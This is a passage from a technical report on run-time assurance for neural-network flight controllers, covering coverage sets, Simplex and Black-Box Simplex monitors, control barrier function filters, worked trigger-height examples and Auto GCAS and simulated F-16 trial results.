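RTA therefore moves the level A work to the monitor and recovery controller. This helps because engineers know how to do that work for conventional components, whose requirements they can trace to code. A neural-network monitor would bring back all the gaps in the evidence.

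### Coverage

An RTA system protects the aircraft only where both detection and recovery work. F3269-21 defines its coverage as

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of operating points, such as combinations of height and speed, where engineers have shown before flight that a particular recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. Each M is the set where they have shown that a particular monitor detects misbehaviour. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the points in both.

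Suppose the landing jet has a monitor that works at every height and two recovery controllers. One climbs away from the runway, and the other completes the landing with a conventional control law. Engineers have shown that the first works from 20 metres upwards and the second works below 12 metres. To land, the jet must cross the gap between 12 and 20 metres, which takes about two seconds. The standard allows coverage to consist of separate regions but forbids using the RTA system outside them. The developer must therefore extend the range of one of the recovery controllers, or end the network's control at 20 metres and leave the rest of the landing to the pilot or an approved conventional system.

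The formula slightly overstates coverage. It would count a height as covered even if the only monitor that works there can trigger only the climb and the only recovery that works there is the conventional landing. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter condition that avoids this problem by requiring each operating point to have a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery function.

### Partial credit for grey-box controllers

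Engineers can still use what they know about the controller. In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) look for a cheaper way to approve autopilots for light aircraft, and argue that the controller "need not be a total black box". They think some evidence that the autopilot works in part of its flight envelope under stated conditions, such as reliable sensor inputs, strengthens the case for approval. They also say developers should design the autopilot with RTA in mind, or instrument its code so that engineers can see the reasoning behind its calculations in flight. This is the "partial credit" that Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

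The credit can make the protection less intrusive. In the pitch-rate example, a proof that the landing network never uses more than a quarter of the available elevator would cut the pitch rate it can add from 4 degrees per second to 1, so the monitor's threshold could rise from 2 degrees per second to 5. The credit doesn't lower the assurance level of the protection. Hook and colleagues still assume that the monitor, switch and recovery system meet the highest level the whole system needs.

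Evidence about the controller can also reduce how reliable the RTA system has to be. An accident requires a dangerous command and an RTA system that fails to stop it, so if the two are independent,

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × probability that the RTA system misses one

If engineers know nothing about the network and assume it issues one dangerous command per hour, the RTA system can miss only one in a billion of those commands. If 300,000 failure-free hours support a rate below one per 100,000 hours, it can miss one in 10,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because such probabilities are hard to establish for software and a situation that causes the network to make an error might also cause the monitor to make one.

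The rule against catastrophic single failures may matter more. If the safety argument assumes that the network could issue its worst command at any moment, a failed monitor is, on a strict reading, enough to cause an accident. The developer would then need redundant monitors, or some other way to detect the failure and make the aircraft safe in time. If the developer can show that dangerous commands are rare, it is easier to argue that an accident takes two failures.

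Hook and colleagues go further and claim that engineers can argue that a function is safe in a particular context if they have tested, examined and proved it safe there, even if its software did not go through design assurance. They point out that nobody tests conventional software exhaustively either. Their argument seems reasonable for a simple autopilot whose response varies smoothly, but it is less convincing for a large network with no proven limit on its sensitivity.

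They also recommend several recovery mechanisms for different parts of the flight envelope. Earlier research used a single recovery controller, and the advanced controller had to stay where the recovery controller worked, which made any gain in performance hard to justify.

### Retraining without redoing the safety case

If the safety argument doesn't depend on the controller's weights, developers should be able to change them without repeating the argument. This is one of RTA's main attractions for learned controllers, which developers may want to update often. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) gives the goal as getting the FAA to agree that drone makers can change the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. The aim in F3269-21 is only to minimise changes to the approval after an upgrade.

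Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out conditions under which the promise holds. They consider a gate that either passes a controller's proposed command or hands over to a fallback. The safety guarantee survives any change of controller if three conditions hold:

- **No bypass:** the controller can't reach the actuators except through the gate.
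- **A sound set of allowed commands:** the gate calculates which commands to allow without relying on the controller's claims, and every command in the set keeps the system safe and the fallback usable.
- **A design-time certificate:** evidence gathered before operation shows that the allowed commands and the fallback together keep the system safe.

The second and third conditions may each fail with some small probability. Over a whole run, the chance of a safety violation is then at most

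Γ + Σεₜ + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the gate treats as possible, εₜ is the chance that the gate's calculation at step t allows a command that is unsafe somewhere in that range, and η is the risk left over in the design-time evidence. None of these terms depends on the controller, so the limit would still apply even if developers swapped the controller during operation for one designed to cause harm.

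The sum can grow quickly in a fast control loop. If each εₜ were one in a million, the 800 commands in the last eight seconds of a landing would contribute up to 8 in 10,000. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a gate that checks commands by exact calculation, with no randomness. Every εₜ is then zero, and the remaining statistical risk comes from estimating the state. If engineers have a separate 95 per cent range for each of the Citation's ten state variables, and the errors are independent, all ten ranges contain the true values only about 60 per cent of the time.

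Wan and colleagues require a sound set because testing proposals one at a time fails when a controller can keep proposing commands until one passes. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe commands, its errors are independent, and every command the controller proposes is unsafe. The chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent with ten attempts and 92 per cent with 50. The landing network proposes only one command per step, but a route planner might generate dozens of candidates and fly the first one that passes. A gate that skips its checks whenever the controller reports high confidence is also unsound, since a retrained controller might always do so.

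The gate's sensors set another limit. Suppose a nose-up command is safe with a clean wing but would stall an iced one. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the allowed risk of admitting an unsafe command when the wing is iced, and β is the chance of rejecting the safe command when the wing is clean. The third term, δ, measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and α is 1 per cent, the gate must reject the command at least 89 per cent of the time when the wing is clean. Developers can avoid this by keeping the aircraft out of icing conditions, by allowing only commands that are safe in both cases, or by handing over to the fallback.

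The theorem covers a single gate, so an aircraft with separate gates for its elevator and engines would need further analysis. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the set of safe commands and the design-time certificate are already available, although producing them is much of the practical work.

Claiming partial credit reduces this freedom, because any supporting proof or flight record applies only to the old weights. A developer who expects to retrain often may therefore prefer to claim no credit and accept more interventions.

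A retrained controller needs some review even if it receives no credit. According to Wan and colleagues, a worse controller reduces only performance, because the gate rejects more of its commands. But if a new version of the landing network triggers twice as many aborted landings, it creates extra work for pilots and air traffic controllers. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate in the system's specification, and the developer would have to check that the new version still meets it.

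### A decision procedure and three cases

An engineer can combine EASA's objectives with the ASTM standard as follows:

1. Use the safety assessment to find the worst effect of a wrong output that nothing catches, and the assurance level that follows from it.
2. List the explainability and learning assurance objectives that the developer can't meet at that level.
3. If the remaining risk is acceptable, approve the controller without an external bound. If not, require one.
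4. Check that every operating point has a monitor and a suitable recovery, and shrink the operational design domain (ODD) where it doesn't.
5. Hold the RTA components to the level found in step 1.
6. Record every fact about the controller that the argument uses, since each needs fresh evidence after retraining.

An advisory display that recommends cruise altitudes, like the Collins network at level D, can probably stop at step 3. The pilot has time to check a recommendation and can ignore a bad one, so an off switch may be enough. A collision warning is also advisory, but the pilot has only seconds to respond and can't check it properly, so a wrong warning might be as dangerous as a wrong control movement. EASA warns that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

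A grey-box autopilot for a light aircraft might combine a classical roll law with a learned correction of limited size. Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, explain that autopilots normally have to meet the highest standard because a failure could be catastrophic, which helps make them expensive. Installing even a simple one in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and an autopilot sometimes cost more than the aircraft was worth. Yet loss of control causes over 40 per cent of fatal accidents in general aviation, many of which an autopilot could prevent. Skoog and Hook propose leaving the autopilot uncertified, adding an assured monitor and using the pilot as the recovery controller.

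The monitor then has to disengage the autopilot early enough for the pilot to recover. Skoog and Hook illustrate this with a simplified aircraft that must not bank beyond 90 degrees. The table gives the latest safe moment to hand over, calculated with their equations, for an aircraft rolling towards that limit at 60 degrees per second.

| Pilot's response | Latest bank angle for handover |
|---|---|
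| None; the roll dies away naturally | 60° |
| Full opposite control after half a second | 69° |
| Full opposite control at once | 79° |

The team chose a half-second reaction time for demonstration, and a pilot who isn't expecting the handover could take longer. In early tests on a small drone, the monitor handed control to the pilot so often that it was sometimes unclear who was flying, and the team concluded that the alert had to be prompt and aggressive. If the pilot can't react in time, the developer can add an automatic recovery controller and keep the pilot as a second backup, as Nagarajan and colleagues describe for a machine-learning autopilot. The grey-box autopilot therefore needs an external bound. The limit on its learned correction can earn partial credit, but the developer must verify it again after every retraining.

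The landing network is a black-box controller in the inner loop, the fast part of the control system that moves the elevator directly. It needs a bound with every component at level A. The pilot can't be the only recovery, because a wrong command a few metres above the runway leaves almost no time to react. Even a complete bound wouldn't make the network certifiable in Europe for now, since EASA's initial policy excludes machine learning at levels A and B. In the United States, the developer would have to negotiate the evidence with the FAA. If the developer can't close the gap in coverage between 12 and 20 metres, the engineer could at most support letting the network fly the approach down to 20 metres.

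## Computing the safe limits and the rule for overriding

The safety argument for the landing network relied on a set of recoverable states and a monitor that keeps the aircraft inside it. Engineers still have to work out which states belong in that set and write the rule for overriding the network.

### Why "not yet in danger" is too weak a test

An aircraft may be breaking no safety rule now, such as the rule against touching the ground, and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. In their 2022 tutorial on run-time assurance, Hobbs and colleagues call the states that break no safety rule the constraint set. A car driving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time.

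Suppose an aircraft at height z is descending at v metres per second, and its recovery is a pull-up that slows the descent by a = 20 metres per second every second. The pilot would feel about 3 g. The aircraft loses v²/2a metres before it levels off, so the height it has to spare is

h = z − v²/(2a)

At 50 metres per second, the pull-up takes 62.5 metres. An aircraft at 60 metres is still intact, but h is −2.5 and this pull-up can't save it. The safe set contains only the states where h is zero or more. (If the aircraft is level or climbing, h is simply its height.)

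A safe set has to be forward invariant, which means that once the state is in the set, it stays there:

x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

During the pull-up, z falls at v metres per second. The term v²/2a falls at the same rate, because the descent speed v decreases at rate a. Their difference, h, therefore stays constant, and an aircraft that starts the pull-up with height to spare finishes it with the same amount. Over flat ground, it can then fly level indefinitely.

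Whether a set is forward invariant depends on which controller is flying the aircraft. If the network holds a steady descent, h shrinks until the aircraft crashes, so the same set is not forward invariant under the network. A set is control invariant if at least one available control law can keep the state inside it. The largest such set is the viability kernel, and if the state is outside it, no controller can prevent an eventual violation. A weaker recovery controller gives a smaller safe set. With a pull-up of 10 metres per second squared, the aircraft would need 125 metres instead of 62.5.

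The formula for stopping distance also works for spacecraft if orbital effects are small. Hobbs and colleagues simulate a 50-kilogram spacecraft with half a newton of thrust in each direction. It can change its speed by only one centimetre per second each second, so it needs 50 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop from half a metre per second.

### How opacity raises the trigger height

A real recovery doesn't begin at once. Suppose half a second passes between the aircraft crossing the monitor's threshold and the pull-up taking effect, and the measured height may be 15 metres too high. The network is still flying during that half-second. If it can accelerate the aircraft downward at b metres per second squared, the monitor has to trigger at a measured height of

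H = vτ + ½bτ² + (v + bτ)²/(2a) + e

where τ is the delay and e the height error. The first two terms are the height lost during the delay. The third is the height lost in the pull-up, which now starts from a faster descent. The table gives the results for an aircraft descending at 50 metres per second.

| What engineers can rely on | Lost during delay | Descent rate at pull-up | Lost in pull-up | Height error | Trigger height |
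|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the aircraft's physical limit, b = 10 m/s² | 26.3 m | 55 m/s | 75.6 m | 15 m | 116.9 m |
| An assured limiter, b = 2 m/s² | 25.3 m | 51 m/s | 65.0 m | 15 m | 105.3 m |
| A constant descent rate, b = 0 | 25.0 m | 50 m/s | 62.5 m | 15 m | 102.5 m |

The downward acceleration in the first row, 10 metres per second squared, is roughly that of an aircraft whose wings have stopped producing lift. If the elevator could double that acceleration, the trigger height would rise to 132.5 metres.

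In this example, the safe limit must allow for 14.4 metres of extra height loss because the network's behaviour is unknown. Only 1.3 metres of that is lost during the delay. The other 13.1 metres is lost in the pull-up because it starts at 55 metres per second instead of 50.

The extra height needed when assuming the worst about the network also depends strongly on the delay. It would be 32.5 metres with a one-second delay, but only 2.6 metres with a tenth of a second. A monitor and recovery controller that responded in a tenth of a second could wait until 85 metres, even while assuming the worst about the network. That is lower than the 102.5 metres that perfect knowledge of the network allows with the slower equipment. Engineers who can't inspect the network may therefore gain more by speeding up the equipment around it.

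Developers might argue for the smaller margin if the network had never accelerated downward at more than 2 metres per second squared in 10,000 simulated descents. If the engineer accepts this and sets the threshold at 105.3 metres, and the network then accelerates downward at 10 metres per second squared, the aircraft could hit the ground while still descending at more than 21 metres per second. But if the height measurement happened to be exact, the aircraft would clear the ground by 3.4 metres, so the mistake could go unnoticed through several real recoveries before it caused an accident.

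An assured limiter between the network and the elevator justifies the smaller margin because it caps every command, including those nobody has seen. Engineers can develop it to the same assurance level as the monitor, and it keeps working after the network is retrained. A verifier's proof about the network could also justify a smaller margin until the next retraining, if engineers combine it with an aircraft model that turns elevator commands into accelerations. But the limiter makes the aircraft less agile, at least at the heights where it is active. The 102.5-metre figure is probably unachievable in practice, since a gust can push the aircraft down whatever the network does.

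### When a margin becomes a nuisance

A large margin is safe but can make the system unpopular with pilots. The developers of the F-16's ground-collision system ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

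A 1995 study tested how late a recovery has to start to avoid being a nuisance. Pilots flew towards the ground and started recovering when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the team decided that a recovery started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not be a nuisance.

The ground-avoidance example passes that test. Suppose the monitor triggers at 116.9 metres, but the network was only holding a steady descent and the height measurement was exact. The pull-up then bottoms out at 29.4 metres, so the recovery could have started about 0.6 seconds later. Roughly half of that time allows for the network's opacity, and the rest allows for possible error in the height measurement.

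The same formula would not work for a landing. At the landing jet's sink rate of 3.7 metres per second, it gives a trigger height of about 20 metres, 15 of which allow for error in the measured height, so the monitor would interrupt every normal landing. The F-16 system avoids this by staying inactive during landings, but that is when the landing network needs protection. The landing jet needs a more accurate height measurement as well as its second recovery controller, which completes the landing.

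### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is the standard design for switching to a simpler controller. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it as a way to introduce new control software while a system keeps running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Lui Sha developed the idea further in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

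Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. One is slow but proved correct, and the other is fast but unverified. A computer can safely use the fast program if a small verified routine prevents that program from altering the items and checks that its output is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

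There is no quick test of whether an elevator command is correct, so Simplex checks only whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can handle. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the monitor accepts it, giving it what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's main aviation example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha also notes that a flight guidance system developed only to level C may steer an autopilot developed to level A. A bounded network would extend an established practice, though in these cases the less assured component is conventional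 software, with requirements and code that engineers can read.

Hobbs and colleagues give the switching rule for a safe set that engineers have computed in advance:

1. Predict the state that the network's command would produce by the next control step.
2. If that state is in the safe set, pass the command on.
3. If it isn't, send the recovery controller's command instead.

When the monitor rejects a command, it has only predicted the bad state, so the aircraft is still in the safe set and the recovery controller can keep it there.

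This rule makes up for some of the network's opacity, because the monitor reads each command before the aircraft carries it out. For example, ignoring delay and height error, suppose the network issues a command every tenth of a second and the aircraft is at 70 metres, descending at 50 metres per second. If the network commands a steady descent, the aircraft will be at 65 metres at the next step and need 62.5 for the pull-up, so the monitor accepts the command. If the network commands a downward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the aircraft will be at 64.95 metres and need 65.03, so the monitor rejects the command. A monitor that measured only the aircraft's motion would have to assume the harsher command every time.

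The monitor gets this information from the command and a model of how the aircraft responds, not from inside the network, so retraining the network doesn't invalidate it. The advantage shrinks if engineers can't predict the response well, or if some of the delay comes after the monitor's check and the monitor doesn't account for commands that have been sent but haven't yet taken effect.

Simplex relies heavily on the recovery controller. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, summarises the paper's argument that adding a different second component can make a system more or less reliable, and that the important thing is to have a simple, reliable core. On that view, a second neural network would make a poor recovery controller, however differently it was trained. Damage to the aircraft can undermine even a simple controller, because the aircraft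 no longer responds as the design assumed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha set out to address this problem in *RSimplex*.

### Safe sets computed in advance or found in flight

The formula for h gives the safe set for ground avoidance, but few real problems are that simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment) that engineers have a standard method for computing a recovery controller and its switching rule when the plant and its limits are linear. No direct method exists for nonlinear plants and limits.

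Engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, the kind of certificate that falls over time like stored energy. Hobbs and colleagues use an example in which a vehicle's position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The recovery controller commands an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, and the function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under this controller, V changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive. If V starts at 1 or less, it never rises above 1, so the ellipse V ≤ 1 is forward invariant. The ellipse fits inside the square of allowed states and covers about 69 per cent of it.

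Some states outside the ellipse are safe. For example, with the vehicle at rest at position 1, V is 1.2, so a monitor that relied on the ellipse would reject this state, even though the recovery controller would bring the vehicle back towards the centre without breaking either limit. The primary controller loses room to operate because the proof doesn't cover all the safe states. This loss tends to grow with the number of state variables, and for complex aircraft the calculation may be impossible.

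The alternative is to simulate the recovery during the flight. The monitor takes the predicted next state and calculates the path the aircraft would follow from there under the recovery controller. It accepts the state if the path breaks no rule and ends in a backup set, a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely. In the example above, the ellipse can serve as the backup set. A simulation that starts at rest at position 1 enters the ellipse in less than a second, so the monitor can accept that state after all.

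The choice of backup set depends on the vehicle. A drone that can hover may stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft can circle. A spacecraft near another one can follow a path around it that needs no thrust. In the standard approximation, this path is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, and engineers choose one large enough to keep the two spacecraft apart.

The F-16's ground-collision system simulates its recovery because terrain varies. In the earlier ground-avoidance example, the delay and pull-up together last up to 3.25 seconds. At a forward speed of 200 metres per second, the aircraft covers 650 metres in that time, so a trigger height calculated for flat ground could be far too low if there is a ridge ahead. A monitor with a terrain map can simulate the recovery over the actual ridge, whereas a precomputed table would need an entry for every shape of hill.

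The F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots recognise it from their training. Other designs have three or more manoeuvres, and the related system that prevents collisions between aircraft evaluates nine. With several available, the monitor can wait until the last one is about to become impossible, which reduces unnecessary interventions.

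Computers simulate the recovery path as a series of points, so the aircraft could break a rule between two of them without the simulation showing it. At 50 metres per second, points a tenth of a second apart are 5 metres apart. Engineers can use closer points or add a buffer. Prediction errors also tend to grow with the length of the path, so a larger backup set helps with both accuracy and computing time because the path reaches it sooner.

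Gusts and sensor errors make the calculation harder because the monitor must then enclose every path the aircraft might follow. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in all. The robots followed simple linear equations, and the calculation is much harder for a full aircraft model.

### Black-Box Simplex

Simplex treats the primary controller as a black box but requires a trusted recovery controller. Mehmood and colleagues remove that requirement in Black-Box Simplex. The recovery controller can be a neural network or even contain known errors, because the monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it.

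The monitor always stores one plan, a list of commands that it has already found to be permanently safe. This means that the aircraft breaks no rule while it carries out the list and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. At each control step:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The recovery controller builds a new plan that starts with that command and continues with a recovery.
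3. The monitor simulates the new plan to check that it is permanently safe.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
5. The aircraft carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from the list. If only one command is left, the monitor keeps it and repeats it.

The aircraft in the earlier example is at 70 metres, descending at 50 metres per second, and receives a command every tenth of a second. The primary controller proposes one step of steady descent. The recovery controller adds 25 pull-up commands, enough to stop the descent in 2.5 seconds, and a final command to fly level. In simulation, the aircraft levels off at 2.5 metres, so the monitor stores the plan and the aircraft descends to 65 metres. The primary controller then proposes another step of steady descent, which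 would leave the aircraft at 60 metres, 2.5 metres too low to complete the pull-up. The monitor rejects the new plan, and the aircraft starts the stored pull-up.

The safety proof is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, by assumption. Any new plan the monitor accepts is permanently safe because it passed the check. If the monitor rejects a new plan, the aircraft carries out the next command of the old plan, and the rest of a permanently safe plan is still permanently safe. Every command the aircraft carries out therefore belongs to a permanently safe plan. The proof makes no assumption about either controller. For example, if the recovery controller added 25 commands to dive, the simulated aircraft would hit the ground and the monitor would keep the old plan.

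The designers have to supply the first safe plan themselves. This is much easier than building a recovery controller that works from every state the primary controller might reach, because the plan only has to work from one state. Mehmood and colleagues gave their simulated F-16s a plan in which every aircraft flies in clockwise circles forever.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy the proof, but the primary controller would never fly the aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove that the primary controller keeps full control under three conditions. Each of its commands must leave at least one permanently safe plan available, the recovery controller must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. Real components will not fully meet the last two conditions. The aircraft still remains safe, but the monitor sometimes overrides the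 primary controller needlessly. The primary controller regains control automatically once the recovery controller again produces a plan that passes the monitor's check.

A simulation has to stop at some point, so it cannot show by itself that a plan is safe forever. For the F-16s, the monitor accepts a plan only if, at the end, every aircraft is banked at less than 15 degrees and the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds. If all the aircraft then fly straight, they can only move further apart. This argument depends on the autopilot levelling the wings, because at the simulated speed of about 246 metres per second, an aircraft banked at 15 degrees still turns by about 0.6 degrees per second.

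Computing time can also limit the method. Mehmood and colleagues' F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Their monitor chose a plan every two seconds, so a single processor could simulate about 110 seconds ahead for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds ahead for 15. More processors or faster code would help. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of the work, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, that the architecture suits a system poorly if the checks often time out, since the aircraft then keeps flying old plans.

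The method would need some changes for the landing network. The F-16 plans consist of turn instructions, which conventional low-level controllers carry out, and the aircraft can safely keep repeating a circle. The landing network moves the elevator directly, and an aircraft that holds one elevator position indefinitely can drift away from level flight, so the network's stored plan would probably have to end by handing control to an assured autopilot. A fixed list of commands also can't correct for gusts, so the range of possible paths widens as the plan goes on.

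The monitor and its model of the aircraft must be trustworthy, even though neither controller needs to be. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend running the two controllers on separate hardware so that a crash in one of them can't stop the monitor. In practice, Black-Box Simplex requires engineers to prove a fast, accurate simulator correct instead of the recovery controller.

### Filtering commands with a barrier function

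A safety filter changes the network's command as little as possible instead of handing control to another controller. Engineers first need a function h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, like the spare height in the ground-avoidance example. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo showed that, under fairly mild conditions, such a set is forward invariant if h never decreases at the boundary, where h = 0.

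A filter that acted only at the boundary would act abruptly, and any error would carry the aircraft outside. Filters therefore apply a condition everywhere in the safe set:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large, so the condition lets h fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the allowed rate of fall also approaches zero. If every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies this condition, engineers call h a control barrier function.

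At each step, the filter finds the command u that minimises

|u − u_des|²

among those that satisfy the condition, where u_des is the command the network asked for. For most vehicle models, the condition is linear in u. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

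Suppose a drone is 20 metres from a wall and its primary controller commands the closing speed directly. Let h be the distance d, which falls at the rate u, and let α be 0.5 per second. The condition becomes

−u + 0.5d ≥ 0, so u ≤ 0.5d

At 20 metres from the wall, the drone may approach at up to 10 metres per second. The filter reduces a network command of 15 metres per second to 10 and passes a command of 8 unchanged. Even if the network keeps commanding 15, the drone slows as it gets closer, with the distance halving every 1.4 seconds, and in theory it never reaches the wall.

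The choice of α determines how early and how sharply the filter acts. With α = 0.5, it begins to slow a drone flying at 15 metres per second when the wall is 30 metres away, and the drone has to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. With α = 2, the filter does not act until the wall is 7.5 metres away, but the drone then has to brake at 30 metres per second squared, or about 3 g. Few drones could brake that hard, so the guarantee would not hold for most of them at the larger value.

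A barrier function based only on distance works because this drone's controller commands speed. Many aircraft and spacecraft controllers command forces or accelerations, which don't change the distance at once. The acceleration doesn't appear in dh/dt, so the filter can't use the condition to choose a command. A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance, as the ground-avoidance one does:

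h = d − v²/(2a)

If v is the closing speed, a is the strongest braking available and u is the acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the drone can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and is approaching a wall 20 metres away at 10 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so h is 10. With α = 0.5, the filter requires it to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, even if the network's command is to speed up. When h reaches zero, the filter requires the full 5. The drone can always brake as hard as the filter requires, so the guarantee holds as long as the model is accurate.

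Engineers can also account for disturbances. If wind might add 2 metres per second to the speed-controlled drone's approach speed, the filter lowers the allowed speed from 10 metres per second to 8. With several kinds of disturbance, the filter often needs to check only the combinations of their extreme values, because the condition is linear in them too.

This calculation includes margins for uncertainty about the drone, the wind and the sensors. Like the Simplex rule that reads each command, it needs no margin for uncertainty about what the network will command, because the filter already has the command.

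### Choosing between switching and filtering

A filter intervenes earlier than a switch, but more gently. If the aircraft is descending steadily at 50 metres per second, and we ignore delay and height error, a Simplex monitor does nothing until about 62.5 metres, then switches to the full pull-up. A filter with α = 0.5 starts to slow the descent at 162.5 metres, and one with α = 2 starts at 87.5 metres.

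Hobbs and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation of a vehicle whose primary controller kept accelerating towards an obstacle. The two switching methods behaved almost identically, whether the safe set came from a formula or from simulating the recovery, and so did the two filters. The filters stayed slightly further from the limit. The choice between a precomputed set and online simulation therefore made little difference to how the vehicle moved in this simple problem, but it does change what engineers have to supply:

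| | Safe set computed in advance | Recovery simulated in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | A large safe set and a recovery controller | A recovery controller, a small backup set and a fast simulator |
| Filtering | A large safe set described by a smooth function, but no recovery controller | A smooth recovery controller, a backup set, and a simulator that also calculates how small changes in the state alter the path |
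| Example of switching | Keeping aircraft apart in traffic | F-16 ground-collision avoidance |
| Example of filtering | Preventing collisions in a robot swarm | Collision avoidance between fixed-wing aircraft |

A filter should have a recovery controller even if the theory doesn't require one, in case the filter finds no command that satisfies its conditions. Mehmood and colleagues see it as an advantage of Black-Box Simplex that the system has a stored plan to follow when a calculation fails. They also worry that an optimisation might perform poorly at a critical moment, but this concern applies mainly to difficult nonlinear problems. With one command and one condition, solving the quadratic program amounts to comparing two numbers and choosing one.

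Switching creates the problem of when to return control to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the aircraft is safe, it may immediately issue the same dangerous command, and control can alternate rapidly between the network and the recovery controller. This can wear out actuators and give passengers a rough ride. Designers can require a wider safety margin before the network resumes control, or keep the recovery controller engaged until a separate condition is met. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

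For a level A system, switching is probably easier to certify. The monitor makes a yes-or-no decision, and engineers can test the recovery manoeuvre by itself. ASTM's standard grew out of this design, although Hobbs and colleagues say its second edition could allow filters. A pilot can also recognise a standard pull-up more easily than a series of small corrections. Filtering is more attractive when the controller often works close to a limit, as in formation flying, where a full recovery would break up the formation each time.

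Engineers can also combine a filter with a switching monitor. In a separate 2022 paper, Hobbs and colleagues analyse a proposed flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A filter would alter the network's commands to prevent a collision or a departure from the test area. A switching monitor would disconnect both the network and the filter if the aircraft left a reduced range of flight conditions. A safety pilot on board would then recover the aircraft, and could also take control at any other time.

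## What trials of bounded learned controllers have shown

The proofs for the safe sets and override rules cover only a model of the aircraft, so the engineer assessing the landing network also needs to know how these mechanisms have behaved when built and run. Most of the detailed results for learned controllers come from simulation, and the system with the strongest service record protects human pilots.

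### Auto GCAS

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has no learned components, saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft between late 2014 and 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. This is good evidence that an automatic system can take control of a fast jet from its pilot near the ground and return it safely.

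Twelve rescues are too few to establish a failure rate for Auto GCAS. A system that failed in 22 per cent of emergencies would still have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The count also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary pull-ups. Confidence in Auto GCAS therefore has to rest mainly on its design and testing, which followed more than three decades of research.

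The system has also rarely had to intervene, because trained pilots seldom put an aircraft on course to hit the ground. It made twelve rescues across the whole fleet in about nine years. A badly trained network might create such an emergency several times an hour, and the system would then face more emergencies in a few days than it did in those nine years.

### Neural networks in simulated F-16s

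Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on groups of simulated F-16s. In this design, a monitor checks every recovery plan before relying on it. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The primary controller was an ordinary autopilot that steered each aircraft to the far side. The recovery controller was the learned part, a set of compressed ACAS Xu networks designed mainly for pairs of aircraft.

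The monitor had to keep all aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, three times the threshold for a near mid-air collision. The table gives the closest approach between any two aircraft, in feet.

| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Networks without the monitor | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 90,000 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

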